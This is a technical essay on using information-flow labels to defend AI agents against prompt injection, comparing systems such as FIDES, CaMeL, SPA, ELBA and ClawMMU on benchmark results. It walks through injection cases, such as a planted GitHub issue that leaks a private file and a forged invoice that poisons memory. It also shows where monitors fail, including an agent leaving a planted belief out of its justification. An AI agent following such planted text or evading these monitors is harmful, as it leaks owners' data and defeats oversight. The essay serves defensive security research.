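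Denning derives the structure of the labels by requiring that a policy be consistent. If $A$ may flow to $B$ and $B$ may flow to $C$, then $A$ must be allowed to flow to $C$, because a program could copy the data to $B$ and then to $C$. Similarly, if a program may store $a + b$ somewhere, it can store $a$ there by setting $b$ to zero, so both inputs must be allowed to flow to the label of the sum. The join is the least restrictive label that meets this condition. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join and a lowest label forms a lattice.

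Denning was concerned with secrecy, where public data may flow to secret places but not the reverse. For integrity, trusted data ($T$) may flow to untrusted places ($U$) but not the reverse, so $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $T \sqcup U = U$. Biba put trusted at the top of his order and took the minimum of the labels, so combining trusted and untrusted data still gives untrusted data.

A more informative kind of integrity label lists every source that may have influenced the data. One label may flow to another if the second contains every source in the first, and the join is the union of the two sets. Denning uses the same structure for records that can contain medical, financial and criminal information. Suppose the agent drafts a comment from the owner's request, a stranger's issue and a note by Ana, a collaborator on the project:

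$$\{owner\} \sqcup \{stranger\} \sqcup \{ana\} = \{owner,\ stranger,\ ana\}$$

With two levels, the same calculation is $T \sqcup U \sqcup T = U$. If the owner lets only the owner and Ana influence comments, both versions block this comment. The longer label also shows why, and it lets the owner decide later to trust the stranger without relabelling old data, but the system has to handle up to $2^n$ different labels for $n$ sources.

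Some labels have to stay fixed while others change with the data. Denning notes that if every label could change, a user with no clearance could gain one by opening a top-secret file. In the GitHub case, the host has to fix the integrity `post_comment` requires, because otherwise an untrusted comment would lower the requirement.

### Influence without copying

Labels are easy to carry along when a program copies or adds values. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a short program that transfers information without doing either. Here `x` is 0 or 1:

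```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program ends, `y` equals `x`, although no statement copies `x` to `y`. This is an implicit flow, in which a value affects a variable by controlling whether an assignment to it runs.

A monitor that updates labels whenever an assignment runs will miss some of these flows. Denning shows this with a program from J. S. Fenton's work. Suppose `a` is untrusted and everything else starts out trusted:

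```
b := false
c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If `a` is true, the third line does nothing, so `c` remains false and trusted. The last line then sets `b` to true, and `b` stays trusted because `c` is labeled trusted. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and untrusted, and the last line does nothing, so `b` remains false and trusted. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` but labeled trusted, because the monitor doesn't account for the influence of an assignment that didn't run. In Denning's solution, the compiler finds every variable that a branch could change and has the program update its label whether or not the branch runs.

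That solution requires a program with branches that someone can inspect, which a language model doesn't have. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating flows inside a model as an open research problem, because models mix all their inputs. Suppose the owner's request mentions two configuration files and says that only one is safe to publish, and the planted issue leads the agent to post the other. A check on the origin of each argument, such as AgentCap's, would accept the file name because it came from the owner, even though the stranger chose which file to post. The low-water-mark rule handles this case because it lowers the whole agent's integrity level, which covers the agent's choices as well as the text it copies. But the rule also restricts calls that the issue didn't affect. This is label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels on data that the restricted inputs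 did not influence.

Some excess restriction is unavoidable even for ordinary programs. Denning and Denning note that a procedure for deciding exactly which flows can occur would solve the halting problem, because it would have to decide whether the assignment in `if f(x) halts then y := 0` can ever run. They instead check every flow that appears in the program's text. Their method therefore rejects a program that copies `z` to `y` only when `x` is both zero and not zero, even though that copy can never happen.

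This limit does not apply to permission lists, which a monitor can check with a lookup. But a lookup cannot determine what influenced a call, so a safe monitor has to overestimate the influence and refuse some harmless calls.

### Noninterference

Labels are a means of enforcement, and one could ask what property they should guarantee. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define such a property for a system that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, $w_u$ the output that user $u$ sees after it, and $P_G(w)$ the same sequence without the commands from a group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every $w$ and every $u$ in $G'$,

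$$[[w]]_u = [[P_G(w)]]_u$$

In other words, nothing $G$ does affects what $G'$ sees. For secrecy, $G$ would be the people who handle the secrets and $G'$ would be the public. For integrity in the GitHub case, $G$ would be strangers, and the outputs would be the comments posted in the owner's name. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the comparison would have to use the probabilities of different comments.

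The attack violates noninterference because the agent would not have published the private file without the planted issue. A run with a genuine bug report also violates it, because the agent would not have replied without the report. Under strict noninterference, then, no agent can answer strangers' bug reports, however careful it is.

Real systems therefore need exceptions. Designers in the early 1980s often provided them through "trusted processes", programs exempt from the policy. Goguen and Meseguer considered it unnecessarily dangerous to leave such a program unrestricted and wanted a precise policy for how it could interact with the rest of the system.

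### Endorsement

An agent under the low-water-mark rule loses its ability to act after reading one untrusted page. The host can restart it with an empty context, but then the agent no longer has the page's contents. Answering a bug report therefore requires raising a label. Narisetty and colleagues, who apply Biba's model to agents, allow this only through endorsement from a trusted channel. Endorsement is the deliberate, authorized raising of some data's integrity label.

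The secure Multics needed something similar because its kernel, the protected core of the operating system, had to accept arguments from untrusted programs. MITRE proposed that the kernel copy each argument into its own memory and check the copy there, so that the program couldn't change the value after the check. An agent's host can likewise copy an issue number out of untrusted text, confirm that the issue exists, and treat the copy as trusted. The check shows that the number is valid, but a stranger may still have chosen it.

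A person can also endorse data. If the owner reads the exact text of a comment and approves it, the host can treat the comment as the owner's own. But a user who clicks "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop endorses every future call without seeing it.

An attacker who controls the endorsement can bypass the scheme. If the agent writes the approval request, planted text can get it to ask "Reply to the bug report with the requested details?" without mentioning that those details include the owner's salary. Narisetty and colleagues cite Willison's point that a user can also be tricked into pasting in a stranger's text, which then has a trusted label from the start.

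Researchers have worked out conditions for safe exceptions. Declassification, the deliberate release of secret data, is robust if an attacker can't influence whether the system releases something or what it releases. Endorsement can't quite meet the same standard, because the data to be endorsed comes from an untrusted source by definition. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement, under which a system may endorse data only if the data's source could have read it. Without this requirement, a bidder in a sealed-bid auction who can't read a rival's bid may still be able to submit "the rival's bid plus one", and will win if the auctioneer accepts it.

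In the GitHub attack, publishing the private file declassifies it, and this declassification isn't robust because the stranger's text caused it. In the honest run, the owner chose the file and the issue before the agent read anything, so the host can record that choice as a trusted decision. But the agent words the comment after reading both the issue and the file, and anything it writes then may combine the stranger's influence with content the stranger can't read. The host can't transparently endorse such text or robustly declassify it. It can publish the chosen file unchanged, as long as the agent adds no text.

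### Certified transactions

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice isn't sufficient to describe integrity policies. They based an alternative on commercial practice, which protected accounts long before computers without using levels of trust. Purdue University's *Integrity* explains that, under one of its principles, even authorized users may not change data however they like, so a clerk authorized to update the ledger still shouldn't be able to make money disappear from it.

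NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes the proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction takes data from one valid state to another, like a bookkeeping entry that changes two accounts so that the books still balance. Users can change protected data only by running certified transactions, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which transaction on which data. The person who certifies a transaction may not run it. A transaction may accept untrusted input if its certifier has established that the transaction either converts the input into valid data or rejects it. Accepting input this way amounts to endorsement by a fixed procedure.

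For the GitHub project, the owner could replace `post_comment` with a `publish_file` transaction that takes an issue number and a file name, posts the file unchanged, and accepts only files on a list the owner maintains. An agent could safely use this tool after reading the planted issue, because a stranger could obtain only files the owner had already agreed to publish. The honest run would succeed if the configuration file were on the list. None of Biba's policies can both block the attack and let the honest run succeed without an endorsement.

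The drawback is that someone has to write and certify a transaction for each kind of job. This is feasible for payments, where a certifier can check the recipient, the amount and the balance. It is much harder for a free-text answer to a bug report, because there is no clear test for whether it is valid.

### One leak, two violations

The GitHub attack violates both integrity and confidentiality, so a monitor could stop it by checking either. To check both, the monitor needs an integrity label and a confidentiality label on each piece of data. MITRE shows that these pairs of labels form a single order, in which data may move toward greater confidentiality and lower integrity. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses both kinds of label for agents.

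The stranger's issue is public and untrusted, and the configuration file is private and trusted. After reading both, the agent's context is private and untrusted. An integrity check on `post_comment` requires a trusted context, and a confidentiality check requires a public one. The two checks agree about the attack but not about some harmless tasks:

| Task | Agent's context before it posts | Integrity check | Confidentiality check |
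|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: post a private file because an issue said to | Private, untrusted | Refuses | Refuses |
| Honest run: answer a bug report with a private file the owner named | Private, untrusted | Refuses | Refuses |
| Thank a stranger for a bug report | Public, untrusted | Refuses | Allows |
| Publish a private file the owner named, without reading any issues | Private, trusted | Allows | Refuses |

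The choice also affects which other harms get through. A stranger could get an agent with only the confidentiality check to post an insult in the owner's name, since that involves no private data. If the agent had only the integrity check, it could publish a private file by mistake if it had read nothing untrusted.

A more permissive monitor could refuse a comment only when both checks fail. It would stop the leak and allow the last two tasks in the table, but it would also let through the planted insult and the mistaken publication. This rule closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but uses labels on the data instead of a list of the agent's tools. The rule still blocks the honest run, because the context has the same labels as in the attack. Allowing that run requires a decision from outside the agent's context, such as the owner's list of publishable files or approval of the exact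 text.

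## Labels on what the agent has read

Under the low-water-mark rule, an agent has a single integrity level, and reading one stranger's issue lowers it for everything the agent does afterwards. B-I-P instead labels each belief separately, where a belief is a statement the agent has taken from something it read, such as "the macOS build fails" or "the settings are in `config.yaml`". These labels only help if the host can still work out which ones belong on the model's next tool call after the model has read several labelled texts.

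### The belief label

Shi and colleagues define a belief label as one element from each of four sets:

$$\lambda \in \Lambda_{src} \times \Lambda_{int} \times \Lambda_{age} \times \Lambda_{path}$$

The fields hold the belief's source, its integrity, its age and the path it took into the agent. The definition leaves the possible values open. In the GitHub case, a host might fill them in like this:

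| Field | Belief from the planted issue | Belief from the configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A stranger's account | The owner |
| Integrity | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Age | Two minutes | Three months |
| Path | Public issue, `read_issue` | Private repository, `read_file` |

Shi and colleagues also require the host to label every input as it arrives, carry the labels through planning, and keep them available for the monitor to look up. They call this obligation belief attribution. It has no rule for combining labels when the model draws one conclusion from several inputs. Information-flow control has such a rule, the join, but it suits some of the four fields better than others.

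Source and integrity fit a product lattice, in which each field has its own order and its own join. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are sets of sources and $i_1$ and $i_2$ are integrity levels, then

$$(S_1, i_1) \sqcup (S_2, i_2) = (S_1 \cup S_2,\ i_1 \sqcup i_2)$$

Age fits Denning's lattice if the label stores the time $t$ at which the information was current. The join of two times is the earlier one, because a conclusion is as old as its oldest input. But a rule such as "don't act on beliefs more than a day old" compares $t$ with the clock, so the same belief can pass the check at noon and fail it at midnight. The lattice needs only two labels to determine whether information may flow from one place to another, while a rule about age also needs the current time.

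Path is the hardest field to fit into a lattice. A lattice can hold the set of components that the data passed through, but the set loses their order. Suppose an account number passes through a program that validates it and a model that rewrites the surrounding text. If the validator runs last, the agent uses a number that passed the check, but if the model runs last, it may have changed the number after the check. Both histories give the same set, so the label has to store the sequence to tell them apart. A belief with several inputs has several sequences, so the label becomes a graph of how the host and the model derived the belief, and it grows with every step.

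Shi and colleagues name taint tracking (following untrusted data through a program) and data provenance as the closest classical ideas. They consider the trust value that B-I-P computes from the label to be new. That seems fair, since source and integrity are ordinary information-flow labels, path is provenance, and age adds a measure of time.

### Why one text affects the label of everything after it

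A language model mixes all its inputs, so any token in its context may influence any token it produces. The safe default is therefore to give each output the join of the labels of everything in the context.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft build this default into their model of the agent loop. The context starts as trusted and public because it holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request. The loop joins each tool result's label with the context's label, and the model's next tool call inherits the combined label.

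This produces label creep very quickly. In one test task, the user named the Slack channel to use, but the agent asked for a list of channels anyway. The unnecessary call lowered the integrity of the context, and the agent couldn't finish the job. In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and no attacks, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks when the monitor ignored the labels and 37.5% when it enforced them. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

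Label creep accounts for only part of that loss. In some tasks the right action depends on what an outsider wrote, so the label is accurate. To find out how much of the loss is avoidable, one can keep untrusted text out of the context whenever the planner doesn't need it.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, does this with variables. The planner is the model that chooses the tool calls. FIDES handles a tool result as follows:

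1. It compares the label of each part of the result with the label of the context. A part that wouldn't raise the context's label goes to the planner as usual.
2. It stores any other part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context keeps its label.
3. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later call. FIDES puts in the stored value just before the call, along with the value's own label.
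4. If the planner needs something done with the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, with a label that joins those of the context and everything the second model read.
5. The planner can also open a variable. The text then enters the context and its label joins the context's label.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into variables, has the quarantined model summarize them, and sends the summary by passing its variable name. An injection in an email can spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one, but it can't change the recipient or add a tool call because the planner never reads the email.

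The monitor can now label a call and its arguments separately. A policy for sending messages might require a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body. In an ordinary agent, the call and its arguments all come from one context, so they have the same label.

This is enough to tell the two GitHub runs apart if `post_comment` may release private data only when the call comes from a trusted context. In the honest run, the owner names the issue and the configuration file. The planner fetches both into variables and posts the file by name. Its context still contains only trusted text, so the monitor allows the post. In the attack, the owner asks only to look at the issues. The planted text is in a variable, and nothing in the planner's context mentions a private file. If the planner opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted, so the monitor refuses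 the post if the planner then follows the planted instructions.

Costa and colleagues point out that this policy is a form of robust declassification. It works only if the agent posts the file unchanged, because a reply that drew on both the file and the bug report would be labeled private and untrusted.

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. After they reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with the monitor switched off. No injection succeeded against either one with the monitor on. The difference between them lies in how much work they complete:

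| Application | Ordinary agent, no monitor | Ordinary agent, monitor on | FIDES, monitor on | Tasks the planner can do without reading untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |

The first three columns give completion rates without attacks. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by hand, and the last column adds up the categories that don't require the planner to see the data. In banking and Slack, FIDES is close to that total, so most of the tasks it still fails there depend on an outsider's text. In workspace and travel it is far below the total, mainly because GPT-4o confused variable names and made needless calls. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. The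 ordinary agent does well in travel even with the monitor on because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context.

The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injections uses it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a real deployment wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

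### Tasks that isolation can't do

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. The calls and the response can use variables in place of the contents, so forwarding three emails is data-independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" isn't, because the planner can't choose its tools until it knows what the tasks are. About 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo depend on the data in this way. One type of banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an agent does when a prompt injection succeeds.

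FIDES offers a partial way out by limiting what the planner can learn. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question that allows only "yes" or "no", or one item from a fixed list, and the software that generates the answer enforces the format. The label then includes the type of the answer, and the types form an order of their own:

$$bool \sqsubseteq enum \sqsubseteq string$$

Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for such a request, reads the one-bit answer, and if it is "yes", has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable. The policy can allow a call that depends on one untrusted bit because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

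This is endorsement with a limit on its size, but a stranger can still determine the bit. Anyone who emails the user can create the calendar entry, and the email also supplies the time and guest list. That may be acceptable for a calendar, but "should I pay this invoice?" also has a one-bit answer. A planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions about the same email lets its sender choose among about a million combinations of answers. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature on AgentDojo, so they have no figures for how many more tasks it allows or how well it resists attack.

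FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. It controls direct data flows, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

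CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. A quarantined model interprets the untrusted text that the tools return, and the privileged model never sees the values the program produces. An injection therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a bad value for an existing step, such as the account number in a payment.

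To deal with bad values, CaMeL attaches an information-flow label to each value, listing where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks these labels to limit where the data may go. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, which is misleading because a classical capability gives its holder the right to use an object.

The lists allow policies that a comparison of two levels can't express, such as "the recipient must come from the user's address book". But Girrens and Wang point out that the security guarantee then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

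Having the language model write a program in advance also makes Denning's method for implicit flows usable again because, unlike the model itself, the program has branches to inspect.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, takes advantage of this. Its planner writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step: calling a tool, questioning a quarantined model, retrieving a stored result, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Before anything runs, a checker works out the label of every value. It also keeps a separate label for the current position in the plan. When the plan branches on an untrusted value, every step inside the branch becomes untrusted, even if its arguments are constants. For example, in the plan "if the issue mentions a crash, post the configuration file", the checker marks the post as untrusted because the stranger's text determines whether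 it happens.

If any step breaks a tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. It doesn't send the error back to the planner, because an attacker might use a series of corrections to steer the planner toward a plan that passes.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. With label checks off, 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded, and SPA completed 53.0% of tasks when not under attack. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, and the completion rate fell to 29.0%. About half of all runs ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool's output to a tool that required trusted input.

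The labels stopped four attacks out of 949 and reduced completed work by nearly half, which seems a poor trade on this benchmark. Planning in advance had already blocked almost every other attack. But AgentDojo mostly tests injected instructions, which a fixed plan ignores, whereas the labels guard against plausible bad values in a correct plan. The four attacks that the labels stopped all came from one banking task. A benchmark with more forged invoices and fewer embedded commands would better test whether the labels justify the lost work.

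### Sub-agents with their own labels

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that lets the agent keep planning after it reads data. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what kinds of effect it can have, such as reading a file or sending a message. ELBA checks each program's type before running it. If the type allows only approved operations, a program that tries to write directly to the disk never starts.

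For information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that gives each computation a "floating" label. The label rises as the computation reads data, and LIO stops the program if it tries to write somewhere the label doesn't allow. Zhou and colleagues describe their policy as low-water-mark, after Biba. Under this policy, an agent that reads untrusted data drops to the privilege of that data's source.

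ELBA isolates a sub-agent by running it inside a sealed computation. The sub-agent's label can rise without changing the outer agent's label, and the outer agent gets back a sealed value that it can pass on without opening. Unlike FIDES's quarantined model, which has no tools, an ELBA sub-agent can use any tool that its current label permits. For example, it could read a stranger's issue, look up the public documentation the issue mentions, and return a draft reply.

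Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows their results alongside those for FIDES and SPA. The FIDES figures are simple averages over the four applications.

| System and model | Tasks | Successful attacks, labels not enforced | Successful attacks, labels enforced | Tasks completed without attacks, labels not enforced | Tasks completed without attacks, labels enforced |
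|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All of AgentDojo | 21 cases | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | All of AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0% | 53% | 29% |
| CaMeL, four newer models | AgentDojo Slack | 0% | 0% | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| ELBA, four newer models | AgentDojo Slack | 0% | 0% | 67–86% | 38–48% |

Only CaMeL and ELBA can be compared directly, because the other rows use different models and tasks. ELBA's developers ran that comparison, and it covers only 21 tasks. Under attack, each system had 105 runs per model and type of attack. With labels enforced, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL with all four models. Without enforcement, it completed more with three of them, but with GPT-5.4 CaMeL did slightly better under two of the three types of attack. ELBA also took about three times as long, because its agents call the model again as data comes in. FIDES appears to lose little when the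 monitor is on, but hiding text had already lowered its score from the ordinary agent's average of 84%.

The zeros for the newer models are little evidence that the defences work, because these models ignored every one of AgentDojo's ready-made injections even without label checks. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harder test to simulate an attacker who always persuades the model. Whenever a sub-agent was about to read planted text, they deleted its real task and gave it only the attacker's text. They ran this test 735 times on each model. With the labels off, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the labels on, none did, but the agents completed only 40–48% of the users' tasks, compared with 67–76% without labels.

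This is the most informative security result of the four because it holds even if the model misbehaves or the attack is clever, as long as the policy and the labels are right.

### Labels that outlast the conversation

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the host drops the labels when it saves a note, the agent may treat an attacker's text as trusted in a later session. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice with the line "use this bank account for all future payments". The agent saves a summary of it in memory. Weeks later, the summary looks like one of the agent's own notes, and the agent pays the attacker.

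SPA stores each result with its label, and the value keeps that label when a later plan retrieves it. In a later session, the planner sees only a description of the result, which an earlier planner wrote before the data arrived. To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five turns. When a later turn needed a stored result, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time with labels enforced. Attacks almost never succeeded, even when Girrens and Wang turned off the label checks and showed stored values to the planner, so they call their attack a weak probe of memory poisoning.

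ClawMMU is a design for memory labels that borrows from the hardware an ordinary computer uses to protect its memory. Each stored item has a label with four fields:

- The owner is whoever produced the item.
- The scope lists the tasks and sessions that may use it.
- The origins are all the stored items it derives from.
- The authority is a level. It runs from Evidence, which the model may read but not act on, up to Policy, which the owner has approved.

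Authority corresponds to B-I-P's integrity field, and owner and origins together cover the source and some of the path. Scope has no equivalent in B-I-P. A derived item gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and a task may use it only if the task may use every one of those inputs. ClawMMU also counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, since injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model saves is therefore Evidence until the owner approves it, even an accurate note of what the owner said a minute earlier. This is safe, but it is an extreme case of label creep, and how much the owner would have to approve is an open question.

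ClawMMU has revocation counters but no age field. Each item has a counter that starts at zero, and each label stores the counters of all the item's origins. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, its counter goes to one. When the agent next retrieves the summary, the summary's label still has zero for the invoice, so the host stops trusting that label. An age limit would have accepted a recent forgery and rejected old notes that were still good. ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside the agent's saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't bring the forgery back. Age is still useful for information that goes out of date without anyone revoking it, such as an account balance.

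When the agent proposes a tool call, ClawMMU checks where the sensitive arguments came from, not why the model chose the call. It would refuse the payment to the forged account but, like AgentCap's check on arguments, wouldn't detect that a planted issue had swayed the agent's choice between two files that the owner named. Permissions that the owner grants in advance, such as for a monthly rent payment, apply only if no untrusted text has entered the context. Hu and colleagues haven't yet implemented ClawMMU, so there are no measurements of its security or overhead.

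### Who assigns the first label?

All these systems carry labels correctly from one step to the next, but someone has to choose the data's initial labels. A wrong label does as much damage as a wrong role or attribute, and the monitor won't detect it.

Some data comes with a good label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers a user's email. Alex has a message from Priya with a preview of the sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to know them yet. The people on each message may already read it, so the confidentiality label of a reply based on both is

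$$\{Alex,\ Priya\} \cap \{Alex,\ Marco\} = \{Alex\}$$

and the agent can't send that reply to Marco without asking. No attacker is involved here. The label catches an honest mistake, which Biba's policies don't.

Integrity is harder to label. Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which can now mark everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private repository as private and trusted. The policy Microsoft describes uses these labels to bar an agent whose context is private and untrusted from posting in public, which stops the original GitHub leak. But the labels depend on where a text is stored, not on who wrote it. A private repository can contain a customer's complaint that an employee pasted in, or code from an outside supplier. An injection in either would be marked trusted, so the agent could follow it and publish private files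 without breaking the policy. Conversely, the owner's own issues in a public repository are marked untrusted.

In a similar case from FIDES's evaluation, a banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The amounts were trusted because no AgentDojo injection uses them, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. The agent judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, and the monitor allowed it.

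In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A planted issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. In one configuration, the agent reads the issue directly and may open the file, but the file is private and `post_comment` accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the post or prompts the user about it. By default, the framework is stricter and hides the issue in a variable from the start.

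If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted and public. Microsoft says that a forgotten tool therefore "fails closed", which is true for integrity, because untrusted data can't trigger a tool that refuses it, but not for confidentiality. If the example agent's developer had forgotten to mark the output of `read_file` as private, the secrets would have counted as public and the check on `post_comment` would have let them through. Developers can change this default, but only if they know about it. They can also declare a fixed integrity level for a tool's output, which replaces the level computed from its inputs. If they declared a summarizing tool "trusted", its summaries of strangers' text would be labeled trusted too.

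Microsoft and GitHub also built an experimental version of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent that keeps a label for its context. It enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own server, so it does not meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every access.

Microsoft lists label creep among the framework's current limitations. Once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. The framework can ask the user to approve a blocked call instead of refusing it. This lets the work continue but makes the user the endorser again. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full set of labels behind the decision. A user who sees "untrusted" on every call after the first issue therefore has little information to distinguish a harmless reply from a leak.

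## Justifying an action by the beliefs behind it

Even if a host labels every text an agent reads, it can't tell which labels belong on the next tool call, because it can't see which texts led the model to make that call. B-I-P requires the agent to declare those texts in its justification for each planned action, and the monitor checks the labels listed there before it allows the call.

### The intent tuple

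In the December 2025 version of B-I-P, Shi and colleagues write a planned action as a tuple:

$$\xi = \langle \alpha,\ args,\ tgt,\ just \rangle$$

The parts are the action, its arguments, its target and its justification. The justification contains a machine-readable set of pairs $(\varphi_k, \lambda_k)$, where $\varphi_k$ is a belief and $\lambda_k$ is its label. For the comment that leaks a private file, the tuple is

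$$\xi_{attack} = \langle post\_comment,\ body = read\_file(private\ file),\ public\ issue,\ \{(\varphi_{issue}, \lambda_{stranger}),\ (\varphi_{file}, \lambda_{owner})\} \rangle$$

Here $\varphi_{issue}$ is the planted suggestion and $\varphi_{file}$ is the content of the file. In the honest run, the action, arguments and target can be identical, but the justification contains the owner's request instead of the planted suggestion:

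$$just_{honest} = \{(\varphi_{request}, \lambda_{owner}),\ (\varphi_{file}, \lambda_{owner})\}$$

A single low-trust belief makes the whole intent low-trust, so the monitor can distinguish these two comments. An empty or unverifiable justification also counts as low trust, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the list blank or making up an entry.

A monitor can check an entry against the host's log to confirm that the agent received the belief with that label. This catches invented beliefs and altered labels, but not omitted beliefs. Suppose the agent leaves out the planted suggestion and lists only the file's content and the owner's request to look at the open issues. Both entries are genuine and trusted, so the monitor accepts the list. Shi and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the list covers every belief the agent consumed.

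The word "consumed" is a problem in the honest run too, because the agent read a stranger's bug report before it replied. If the list includes everything the agent read, both runs have a low-trust belief and the monitor refuses both. If the list includes only the beliefs that led to the comment, someone has to work out which ones those were.

### What older systems accept as a reason

Systems that require a reason for an action are older than AI agents. Sandhu's RBAC models left out rules about the order of operations, and he developed a separate approach for them with R. K. Thomas. In *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control*, they proposed authorizing long-lived tasks instead of reasoning about individual subjects and objects. They developed this into a family of models in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997).

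Under task-based control, the system grants a permission when the work reaches the step that needs it, tracks its use, and revokes it afterward. The state of the work justifies the permission. For example, a clerk can issue a payment once someone has approved the purchase order. For the GitHub agent, the host could turn on `post_comment` when a bug-report task reaches its reply step and turn it off after one comment. A planted issue then couldn't make the agent post when the owner only wanted to look at issues, but it could still change what the agent posts during the reply step.

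Purpose-based access control comes from privacy rules, which often allow people to use personal data for one purpose but not another. Each record has a list of permitted purposes, each request declares a purpose, and the monitor compares them. The monitor has no other evidence of the purpose, so a hospital employee who wants to gossip about a patient can enter "treatment" and see the record.

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) propose a stricter test, under which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan that achieves the purpose as well as possible. They model planning as a Markov decision process, in which actions change the state of the world with certain probabilities and earn rewards for serving the purpose. They exclude redundant actions, so nobody can justify a needless disclosure by adding it to a useful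 plan. An auditor can then compare a log of actions with the best plans.

This test would flag the GitHub attack, since publishing a salary isn't part of any good plan for looking at open issues. But it needs a model of every available action and its consequences. An auditor might write one for a hospital procedure, but writing one for an agent with general-purpose tools would be much harder. The test also can't show why someone took an action that does fit a good plan.

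Proof-carrying authorization, which goes back to Appel and Felten's *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), requires a logical proof. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe the usual design. An untrusted requester supplies credentials and a derivation, and a trusted verifier checks that the derivation establishes the permission. Finding a proof may be difficult, but checking it is mechanical. In the honest run, the proof could use a signed statement from the owner and one rule:

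$$owner\ \text{says}\ publish(f, i), \qquad \big(owner\ \text{says}\ publish(f, i)\big) \Rightarrow permit(publish(f, i))$$

Together these permit the agent to publish file $f$ under issue $i$. A stranger's statement proves nothing, because no rule gives it any force. But owners usually let an agent act for them in general, which adds another rule:

$$\big(agent\ \text{says}\ p\big) \Rightarrow \big(owner\ \text{says}\ p\big)$$

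Under this rule, an agent that follows the planted issue can prove that it may publish the salary. The proof is valid because it establishes who had authority, and the agent had it.

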